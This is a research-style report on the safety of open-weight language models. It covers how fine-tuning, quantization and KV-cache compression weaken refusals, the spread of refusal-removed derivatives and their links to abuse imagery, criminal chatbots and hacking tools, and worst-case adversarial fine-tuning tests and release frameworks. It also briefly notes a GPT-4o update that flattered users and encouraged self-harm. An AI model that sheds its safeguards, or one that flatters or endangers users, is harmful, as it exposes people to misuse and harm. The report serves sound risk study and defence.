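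Compression has less predictable effects. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, compression usually made models less safe but could also make them refuse more, and moderate compression to 4 bits sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. Harsher compression is riskier. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), models compressed to 3 bits gave biased answers to 6–21% of the test questions they had previously answered without bias, and the usual measures of quality did not reveal the change. Bias is a different problem from answering harmful requests, but developers train models to avoid both.

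Meta's tests of Glimmer's 4-bit build measured ability, so they provide little evidence about whether compression affects refusals. Meta could find out by running the same harmful requests through the full-precision and compressed versions.

Software can also weaken refusals without changing any weights. As a model generates text, the software stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a KV cache, which many programs can compress to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this compression on eleven models with between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters. Safe behaviour held up to a certain level of compression and then fell sharply. The fall began at 6 bits for a Qwen model but only at 2 bits for a Gemma model, so no single setting was safe for all of them. The standard measure of text quality, how well the model predicts text, did not detect the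 collapse.

Fine-tuning and compression are risks of letting other people run and modify a model, and they affect a single-file release as much as a divided one. Separability causes an accident only when a part is missing or unfamiliar, such as a filter that a host didn't install. In all of these cases, testing the finished system's refusals would be more useful than knowing how many files the developer published.

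### Do closed models share the weakness?

Gomes argues that restricting open weights addresses the wrong problem. Nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet Qi and colleagues undid its safety training through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. On this view, any model that customers can fine-tune has the same vulnerability, which a rule covering only downloadable weights would not fix. Gomes also expects such a rule to push some users towards informal or foreign services that are harder to oversee.

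He is right that the mechanism is the same. Casper and colleagues regard open weights as the harder problem, but they acknowledge that several experiments they cite on harmful tampering used companies' fine-tuning services. The main reply is that a company offering such a service can check what its customers do and still controls the model afterwards.

Before training, providers run classifiers over the examples a customer uploads and reject the job if the classifiers flag too many, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) explains. Providers can also test the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on two harmless sets of examples, for $17.42 and $37.95. OpenAI's log recorded a safety evaluation, and the results suggested that the company had built in some protection.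 The researchers couldn't tell what the protection was or how well it worked, which is a disadvantage of closed services for anyone trying to verify their safety.

Attackers can evade checks of the training data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier attacks that encoded harmful material so that each example looked innocent, and others that used only harmless requests. Providers therefore need to examine the trained model as well as the examples.

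Egler (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent detected 56.2% of hostile fine-tuning jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones, and it caught some encoded attacks that had escaped both data moderation and ordinary safety tests. This is useful but far from sufficient. If 10 of every 10,000 jobs were hostile, the agent would catch five or six and also flag about 100 harmless jobs, so roughly 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. A provider would need people to review the alarms and would still miss four or five attacks.

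An attacker who gets past the provider's safeguards gains less than someone with an open model whose refusals have been removed, because the attacker's altered model stays on the provider's computers, where the provider can still shut it down. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

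A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve service to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no safety reason, so the closure isn't evidence that the company considered the service dangerous. But Gomes's April 2026 claim that most commercial providers offer fine-tuning may soon be out of date as a result.

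His comparison is most accurate for accidents. A business that fine-tunes a closed model on harmless data can weaken its refusals as easily as one that fine-tunes Glimmer, and Egler reports that the auditing agent still had difficulty detecting subtle losses of this kind. The models that OpenAI's customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

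## What modified versions circulate, and what harm has been traced to them?

Thousands of modified language models are free to download, including many that answer requests the originals refuse. Researchers have linked open models to sexual abuse imagery, criminal chatbots and hacking tools. When they identified the cause, it was usually that someone had changed the weights or that the model had never been trained to refuse. None of the harms they describe depended on someone leaving out a vision encoder or a drafter.

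### Kinds of derivative

Public hosts such as Hugging Face carry compressed copies, text-only copies, fine-tunes for purposes such as legal work or a less common language, and merges, which combine the weights of two or more models. Any of these can also be a refusal-removed derivative, because people compress and merge models whose refusals someone else has already removed.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well the removal survives compression and merging. They sent 55 harmful prompts to samples of modified models and to the models they came from. Compressed copies answered 68% of the prompts, close to the 72% their uncompressed parents answered. Merging tended to blend the parents' behaviour. In one case, merging a model that answered 85% of the prompts with one that answered 47% produced a model that answered 58%.

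Nobody seems to have counted text-only copies. Deciding what qualifies would be hard, because anyone who downloads only Glimmer's language-model file has one, whether or not they wanted a text-only copy.

### How many refusal-removed derivatives are there?

The best counts come from three surveys of Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched models' names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, which are folders that usually hold one model each. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs ran a similar search for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates and kept 12,360, including 178 harmful datasets. Lin and colleagues labelled 1,218 models, then trained a neural network to find others through links such as a shared parent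 model or a shared set of harmful training examples.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained or fine-tuned | 1,620 | 3,471, including direct edits |
| Weights edited directly | 548 | Counted above |
| Merges | 744 | 547 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |

These totals measure different things. Lin and colleagues counted every model without safeguards, including some that never had any. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases, which by their figures account for about 40% of all downloads. Their most striking example, with more than 19 million downloads, is the unmodified Mistral 7B. 10a Labs' definition fits this section better because it covers only models whose safety behaviour someone deliberately changed. However, GPT-5 sorted the models, and nobody checked the results by hand.

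Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads is the best available for modified models, but it is probably a small share of all open-model downloads. One ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion for about 1,500 prominent open models between November 2023 and March 2026. Some of the 43.1 million may be downloads of models whose refusals were not removed, because Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay".

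NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reported over 6,000 models with directly edited weights, up from about 600 in 2024.

Many people make these models, but a few accounts distribute most of the copies. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had removed refusals from a model, and 61% of them had published only one. Other accounts then made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, and three accounts made 52% of those copies. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts were responsible for 86% of downloads. Businesses take part as well as hobbyists. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned a version of a Mistral model with refusals removed, and community members then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

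### How soon do they appear?

The Combating Terrorism Center reports that people have removed the refusals from large open models "within days" of release, but it gives no measurements. A proper study would have to record each model's release date and the date of the first working derivative, not just the first upload, because some attempts to remove refusals fail.

Other evidence makes a delay of days plausible. In late 2025, a developer released a program that automates the editing, and NPR reports that it can finish in a few minutes. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new models with refusals removed each month before the program came out and about 338 a month afterwards. One account used the program on models from 72 families in 79 days.

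10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website where developers share code, for applications built on models with their refusals removed. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise sped up several months before the editing program appeared, and it coincided with the growth of a service that installs a model with a single command. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that easy installation matters more to developers than a choice of thousands of models.

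### Changing the core and keeping the parts

In August 2026, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B modified to remove its refusals appeared on a public host. Its maker had changed the language model and kept the vision part. Removing the vision part wouldn't have made the model more compliant. Li and colleagues found that refusals of requests that include pictures rely largely on what the language model learned from text, so the edit probably weakened those refusals too.

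Qwen models are often modified. They make up about 80% of the Chinese models in 10a Labs' data, and Chinese models make up 38% of all the models in the data. 10a Labs attributes Qwen's large share to its wide use and availability.

None of the three surveys seems to have counted how many derivatives keep their vision encoders, so the August case illustrates a pattern that nobody has measured directly. The closest evidence is that people rarely cut anything out of the language model itself. Lin and colleagues found only three models out of 11,598 whose makers had removed layers or connections to save space, and nearly all the compressed models kept the whole network. This fits the idea that people who want a compliant model edit or compress the weights and have little reason to remove components.

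### Sexual abuse imagery

The clearest link between open weights and serious harm involves image generators. Bengio et al. and Casper et al. both report, based on earlier work, that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making AI images of child sexual abuse. Casper et al.'s sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and has them taken down. Neither publication gives the share of images that came from each kind of model.

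Changed weights are the main cause here, since the finding concerns generators that people had modified. A missing filter, such as Stable Diffusion's safety checker, may have contributed in some cases, but neither source separates the two causes. Sokhansanj points out that image generators tend to have far fewer parameters than language models, so people more often modify them and run them at home.

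NPR notes that people have also used popular closed chatbots to generate abuse images despite their safeguards, though the companies can at least close those users' accounts.

### Criminal chatbots

Some well-known criminal chatbots used models that didn't need modifying. WormGPT, which its sellers advertised on criminal forums, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open model without refusal training. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings from three such forums and found 32 that involved models without safeguards. Twenty of these promoted applications like WormGPT. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative, often with models modified to remove refusals.

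Lin and colleagues also looked for ordinary websites that sell access to such models. They found 188 candidates and identified the models behind 65 by watching network traffic and reading settings pages and user discussions. They confirmed that 52 sites used at least one open model without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

The paper calls both kinds of service malicious, which is too broad, because erotic fiction between adults is legal in many countries. In a much more serious case, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users hosted prompts that involved child sexual abuse. The service had rules against these prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users disguised new ones. It ran on two modified models whose refusals had been removed, so the changed weights were at least partly responsible, as were the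 people who wrote the prompts and the company that hosted them.

About 71% of the 52 services also offered closed models or open models with safeguards, and the role-play service gave customers on its more expensive plans access to GPT-4.

### Hacking and other crime

Most evidence about cybercrime concerns published tools, and much less is known about attacks. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend refusal-removed models, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. The total included 257 cybersecurity tools, some of which may be for defence, and nine programs for generating malware.

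Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals reviewed 229 such applications and judged 14 (6%) to be malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. The ecosystem may have become more dangerous between the two studies, but the methods also differ. 10a Labs used an AI classifier and counted any application that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include many kinds of application.

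10a Labs also found that the hacking tools' developers usually hadn't modified the models themselves. They took a derivative whose weights someone else had already edited to remove refusals, then added a scaffold of instructions, connections to other software and an interface to direct it towards hacking. This is the best real-world evidence that recombining parts matters for misuse, though the same would work with a single-file model.

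Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers used two models to develop ransomware. A model without refusals wrote a basic version, and a more capable model with safeguards improved it. If criminals can do the same, a weak model without refusals could be useful to them even when it can't produce advanced ransomware alone. But this was an experiment, and the second step depended on the model with safeguards.

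Reports of actual attacks mostly come from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite company security analyses showing that criminals and groups associated with states use AI in cyber operations. Companies can study misuse of their own services far more easily than misuse of downloaded models, so we can probably learn more from these analyses about closed models than open ones. The evidence for open models is mainly anecdotal. NPR describes two cases, neither of which shows that a crime followed. On a cybercrime forum, someone wanted help using AI for scam calls, and another user recommended the automated program for removing refusals. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing.

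### What the evidence leaves out

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can't detect patterns of abuse on private computers or trace an incident back to its source. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese AI company. It also argues that misuse of the largest open models is likely to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes expensive equipment and expertise. However, about 41% of the modified models in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for many laptops.

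Download figures can't fill this gap because they don't count users. Someone who reloads the model on a fresh cloud computer every day adds 365 downloads a year, while someone who downloads it once and gives copies to 50 friends adds one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, which leave out duplicates, because the public counts are less precise. Even a perfect count of users wouldn't show how many meant harm. NPR lists legitimate reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

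Criminal cases are more informative, but they come to light late. The Combating Terrorism Center's article reports more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with a real plot or attack. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The tally doesn't separate open models from closed ones, or modified models from originals, so it can't show how much harm came from versions with refusals removed. A link between an AI tool and an attack also doesn't mean that the attack would have failed without the tool.

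Some researchers conclude from the limited record that AI makes terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they can do. They point out that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley, who wrote the article, largely agrees about this preference but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model with its refusals removed, running on a private computer, fits that description well. That is a good reason to expect terrorists to try such models, but evidence from real cases or realistic tests would be needed to show whether the models would give them much useful help.

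None of these studies records a catastrophe caused by a refusal-removed model. The absence of one since 2023 counts against very high estimates of the risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk is modest or negligible. If such models had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance of three years without one would be 0.4³, or about 6%. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would be 0.9³, or about 73%. The record so far is also a poor guide to the future, because the models people modify are becoming more capable.

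### How derivatives lose their history

A modified model can lose its documentation each time someone copies or recombines it. Suppose someone removes Glimmer's refusals and explains this on the download page. A second person merges that version with another model and renames it. A third compresses the merged model and mentions only the new name. Someone who finds the compressed copy can't tell from its page that it came from Glimmer, or that Meta trained the original to refuse certain requests.

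Real derivatives can have even more complicated histories. Lin and colleagues describe one built from six models in three rounds of merging, and another trained on 47 datasets. The role-play service gave its two models new names, and the researchers identified them only by reading its users' discussions.

Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent in a tag, and *The ATOM Report* uses these tags to count derivatives. A count based on these tags misses any derivative uploaded without one. 10a Labs couldn't identify the original model for about 6% of its entries, mostly compressed copies of models with custom names. For 21% of the refusal-removed originals, it found no indication of how the refusals were removed. Of the 1,620 trained or fine-tuned models in Lin and colleagues' study, only 562 came with a description of the training method.

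Lin and colleagues date the first 36 models without safeguards to 2 March 2022, but these models are probably older. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Hugging Face began recording upload dates that day and assigned the same date to every model uploaded earlier. The 36 models may therefore have appeared at different times.

Copies also spread to other websites. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, about a third, on at least one of five other hosts. Taking down the original doesn't remove these copies. 10a Labs reports that one account had published 936 compressed models before it disappeared from Hugging Face, and that copies continue to circulate.

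Mistakes are harder to correct when a model's history is lost. Tse and colleagues note that a fix for an open model works only if downstream developers adopt it. If Meta found a flaw in Glimmer and published a corrected version, people using a renamed merge might never learn that their copy had the same flaw.

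## How do developers test a release they know will be modified?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can find out how dangerous modified versions might be by making and testing some itself. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, and published the results. Meta tested Muse Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry, but its published assessment doesn't mention removing the model's refusals or retraining it first.

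### Testing the model an attacker would use

Developers of open models have often estimated harm by sending the model dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, point out that this measures only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. In worst-case testing, the developer does the attacker's work itself:

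1. It decides what kind of attacker to imitate, including their skills, money and equipment.
2. It trains the model to stop refusing.
3. It trains the model further in a dangerous field and gives it tools that help there.
4. It measures what the result can do, and compares it with human experts and with models that people can already use.

Removing the refusals matters because a model scores zero on any question it refuses, even if it could answer correctly. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused them all. After the extra training, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

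Wallace and colleagues imitated a technically skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialised training data, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which few real attackers could match.

### What OpenAI found

To remove the refusals, the researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained separate versions for biology and for hacking.

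| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Biology questions, laboratory instructions with planted errors, and practice with a web browser | 264 practice challenges, with a command line and a web browser |
| Effect on scores | Large on several tests | Slight, and within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's four tests, behind on the others | Behind or level |
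| Compared with other open models | Usually ahead | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Testing the model without the browser would have missed some of the danger. Neither change helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and the retrained one didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. It failed mostly for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. In simulated networks that required a long chain of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

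An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might suit someone searching published code for flaws on a private computer, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

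METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. One led OpenAI to add the training on laboratory instructions with planted errors. METR was less satisfied with how OpenAI decided what counts as "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check how the researchers tried to raise the model's scores, but not whether OpenAI was right to consider those scores low enough. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

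The study may also understate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds basic, and that they didn't try teaching gpt-oss the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. METR notes that the study also left out a scenario in which a biology company retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from a much more capable version than any OpenAI tested.

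### Few developers have published similar tests

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They were writing a few months after gpt-oss came out, but there still seem to have been more recommendations for such testing in 2026 than reported examples of it. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. It includes testing open models for worst-case misuse before release, in part by deliberately retraining them to cause harm.

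Z.AI took a different precaution with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Outsiders could therefore find problems while Z.AI could still withhold the weights. But Tse and colleagues don't mention the partners retraining the model, so the partners may have tested only the original version.

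Outsiders can also test a model once its weights are public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers an evaluation that found the earlier GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models in ability and much further behind in safety. Such findings can warn people choosing a model, but they come too late to influence the decision to release it.

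### How Meta assessed Glimmer

Meta has a framework for judging severe risks from its most capable models, which it calls "Frontier AI". According to the model card that Unsloth reposted, Glimmer falls outside that definition because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, as a precaution, and rated it "moderate or lower" for three kinds of risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the model. It ran tests only for chemical and biological weapons, and inferred the other two ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model with the same ratings.

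These are the chemistry and biology scores, with two open models of similar size and the much larger Kimi K3:

| Test | Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
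| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Glimmer is roughly level with the two similar models, and Kimi K3 beats it on every test. Meta concluded that Glimmer is "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". Another set of tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers led to the same conclusion.

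The card doesn't mention a version of Glimmer without refusals or with extra training in biology. Refusals probably didn't distort the scores much, since gpt-oss refused a substantial share of questions on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests. The lack of extra training matters more. Meta also doesn't say whether Glimmer could use a browser during the tests, although it built the model to use tools and browsing made a large difference to gpt-oss.

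The inferred ratings assume that if Muse Spark poses at most a moderate risk and Glimmer is weaker, then Glimmer also poses at most a moderate risk. This works only if Muse Spark's rating describes what the model can do without any outside protection. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes a section on how the company keeps the weights secure, so it concerned a model that outsiders weren't supposed to be able to modify, whereas Glimmer's users can modify it freely.

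The argument also compares two unmodified models, when the relevant question is whether a retrained Glimmer with a hacking scaffold could do more than Muse Spark did in Meta's tests. That seems unlikely for cyberattacks. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can already download, also scores higher than Glimmer on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of command-line work (60.7% to 51.7%). The rating is therefore plausible, but Meta could have checked it with a small amount of fine-tuning.

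### The larger model that followed

In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 itself, under the name Muse Spark Open, so it could no longer argue that the released model was weaker than Muse Spark. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release.

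How reassuring this is depends on which version met the thresholds. The result could depend on refusals that users can remove if Meta tested the model as released, but would also hold for many modified copies if it tested a version without refusals. Meta didn't specify the version in its announcement. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "available soon", which it doesn't appear to have published by early December.

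Meta clearly expected people to modify Muse Spark 1.2, since PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced that the release came with support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to remove gpt-oss's refusals.

### Does a model add risk if similar ones are already available?

Both companies relied partly on marginal risk, the risk that the release itself adds. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss. This comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI retrained only its own model, and the others would probably have scored higher with the same retraining.

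The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. Someone who can already download Gemma4-31B gains little from another model with the same abilities, and withholding that model would deprive honest users of it without making anyone safer.

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores up to 3 points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Ten releases could then raise the best score from 40 to 70 without anyone breaking the rule. The baseline never falls, because nobody can recall published weights. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves, and recommend considering total risk as well as marginal risk.

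The objection applies to a model that is slightly better than the best open one, as OpenAI thought gpt-oss might be in biology. It doesn't apply in the same way if the model is no better, because releasing it doesn't raise the highest score among open models. Meta made the stronger claim that Glimmer was no better than the best open model when it compared Glimmer with larger ones.

But Kimi K3 is far too large for an ordinary home computer, so it is the wrong baseline for the people most likely to run Glimmer. Their alternatives are models like Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. Gemma scores higher than Glimmer on four of the six tests, while Glimmer leads by 4.4 points on laboratory protocols and by less than a point on hazardous biology. Glimmer's marginal risk still looks small by this comparison, but a small model can increase the capability available to home users even when larger models are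 much more capable.

Test scores also miss some of the risk a release adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to search directly because the provider monitors them. Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, so the two may share weaknesses even if Glimmer's knowledge of biology is modest.

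A low marginal risk is also not very reassuring if the baseline is already dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of abilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the systems' safeguards.

### Twenty-four configurations

A developer also has to decide which combinations of parts to test. Glimmer has two optional parts, the vision encoder and the drafter, so people can load it in four ways. They can run each of these with or without filters, and in OpenClaw, Hermes Agent or a scaffold of their own, so there are 24 configurations even if nobody changes the weights.

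Knowing how the parts work makes it possible to skip most of them:

| Part | What to test | Why | Configurations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Only without it | It leaves the output unchanged under the exact checking rule | 12 |
| Vision encoder | Only with it, using both typed requests and pictures | It plays no role in typed requests, so these tests also cover the text-only version | 6 |
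| Filters | With and without | They determine which requests and answers get through | 6 |
| Scaffold | All three | Scaffolds affect different models in different ways | 6 |

There are exceptions. A host that uses a relaxed checking rule should test the model with its drafter. An agent without vision may also find another way to do a task that normally requires looking at the screen, so the text-only version is still worth a few tests.

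Changes to the weights multiply the number of combinations again. Suppose a developer wants to test the original model, a compressed copy, a copy without refusals and a copy trained for hacking. Testing four versions in 24 configurations makes 96 combinations. The shortcuts above reduce this to six configurations per version, or 24 combinations. Someone who removes a model's refusals in order to misuse it is unlikely to install a filter, so the developer can test the last two versions only without one. That leaves three configurations for each of them, and 6 + 6 + 3 + 3 = 18 combinations in total.

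However, there are far more than four ways to change the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that even one standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, training method, number of steps and step size. A safeguard that withstands some attacks can fail against others, and researchers don't yet know which attacks a developer can safely skip. Glimmer's separate parts make testing more laborious, but a developer can list all the official combinations in a minute. Open weights make complete testing impossible, because the developer can only test a sample of the possible changes.

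Meta has already used selective testing for its own service. It ran only the evaluations most relevant to the abilities and intended use of Contemplating, a variant of Muse Spark, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. When version 1.1 gave the model new ways to act, Meta designed the evaluation around them, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers of open models retest whatever is affected by a material change in training data, later training, architecture, tool use or release method. Under such a rule, developers would need to run new tests if they officially supported a new scaffold, but probably not if they added a faster drafter.

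### Proposed thresholds for release

Test results help only if a developer has decided which results would stop a release. The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 covers open models whose dangerous abilities are close to the frontier. It asks developers to weigh four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and who will oversee it
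- the threat source, meaning who might misuse it, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with the resources of an AI developer
- the enabling capability, meaning what a well-resourced group could make the model do by fine-tuning it
- societal resilience, meaning how well society could withstand the harm and recover, for example because companies that make DNA check their orders

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. An open model should therefore cross it at a lower test score than a closed one. Suppose a developer would accept a score of at most 60 on some test, and fine-tuning and better tools could add 15 points. The limit for the unmodified open model should then be 45, or lower if wider access creates further risk.

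The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has maliciously fine-tuned | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the websites that host the model | Releases the model in stages, restricts access to vetted users, or hosts it while evaluating whether to publish the weights |
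| Red | The model crosses a line for a specific danger, such as biological threats or cyberattacks | Suspends or postpones the release |

Developers almost have to run worst-case tests to meet the condition for the green zone, because they can't judge maliciously fine-tuned copies from the original model's refusal rate. Glimmer probably falls outside the framework because it isn't near the frontier. Muse Spark Open is a more natural candidate, but Meta's announcement doesn't give enough information to place the model in a zone.

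Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter testing for models much less capable than the best closed ones. This saves effort but could weaken the standard over time. As closed models improve, an open model that once needed full testing would qualify for lighter testing, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. That would make sense only if society's defences had also improved. The fixed red lines should limit the problem if developers still test thoroughly enough to notice when a model crosses one.

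The four factors have no common unit, and the framework leaves the overall decision to the developer's judgement. Two companies could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a company that wants to publish has a reason to choose green. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes open models. METR's advice to OpenAI would help here too. Ideally, a developer would publish specific thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next, so it couldn't adjust them after seeing a model's scores.

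## What do licences and laws demand of people who modify a model?

Muse Glimmer's licence allows anyone to remove the model's refusals and publish the result. Some other licences forbid this, but developers can do little about people who ignore them. In the EU, people who modify a model rarely take on its developer's legal duties, because the main test is how much computing power they used, not whether they made the model more dangerous.

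### What Apache 2.0 and MIT allow

A licence permits acts that might otherwise infringe the developer's rights, such as copying or changing its files. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and redistribute the licensed work for any purpose. Meta applied it to Glimmer's full-precision weights, compressed files, drafter and vision encoder, so a developer may take the encoder alone and attach it to a different language model.

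People who distribute a modified version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Someone who publishes a version of Glimmer with its refusals removed must therefore disclose that the file differs from Meta's, but doesn't have to say how. Distributors can also add their own terms. For example, a company could sell a version with a filter and forbid its customers to remove it, though those customers could still download Meta's original.

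Under Apache 2.0, a work isn't a derivative if it remains "separable from" the original or merely connects to its interfaces. OpenClaw is therefore not a derivative of Glimmer, and its makers don't have to follow Glimmer's licence. The exception doesn't cover z-lab's drafter, because z-lab made it by fine-tuning Meta's. The distinction has little practical effect here, since the licence requires so little. It would matter more under a licence that banned harmful uses, because the maker of a separate part might not be bound by the ban.

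Meta can't withdraw its copyright permission from people who follow these terms. It could delete the files or release the next version under stricter terms, but everyone with a copy of Glimmer could keep using it. The permission to use Meta's patents can end early, but only for someone who files a lawsuit claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent.

The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for V4 Flash Vision, is shorter still. Users have to keep the copyright and permission notice in all copies or substantial portions of the software. The licence doesn't limit what people can use the software for, and it has no termination clause.

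Supporters of licences without use restrictions argue that banning fraud and hacking in a licence achieves little because they are already crimes, and that vague bans discourage honest companies. The Open Source Initiative maintains the most widely used definition of open source, which excludes any licence that forbids use in a particular field, such as weapons research.

### Does Glimmer's usage policy bind anyone?

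Glimmer's model card refers readers to a usage policy, but the version Meta published in August 2026 has the text "[link]" instead of an actual link. Unsloth's copy of the card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, has the same gap. The card also lists illegal uses and uses that Apache 2.0 prohibits as out of scope. The reference to Apache 2.0 adds almost nothing, because that licence doesn't prohibit any particular use.

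Even with a working link, the policy would probably not bind most users. Apache 2.0 already gives them permission, and its text doesn't refer to a usage policy. Meta would need a separate agreement with each user, and a sentence near the end of a long web page is weak evidence of one. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court held that people who downloaded a free program hadn't agreed to terms they could see only by scrolling past the download button.

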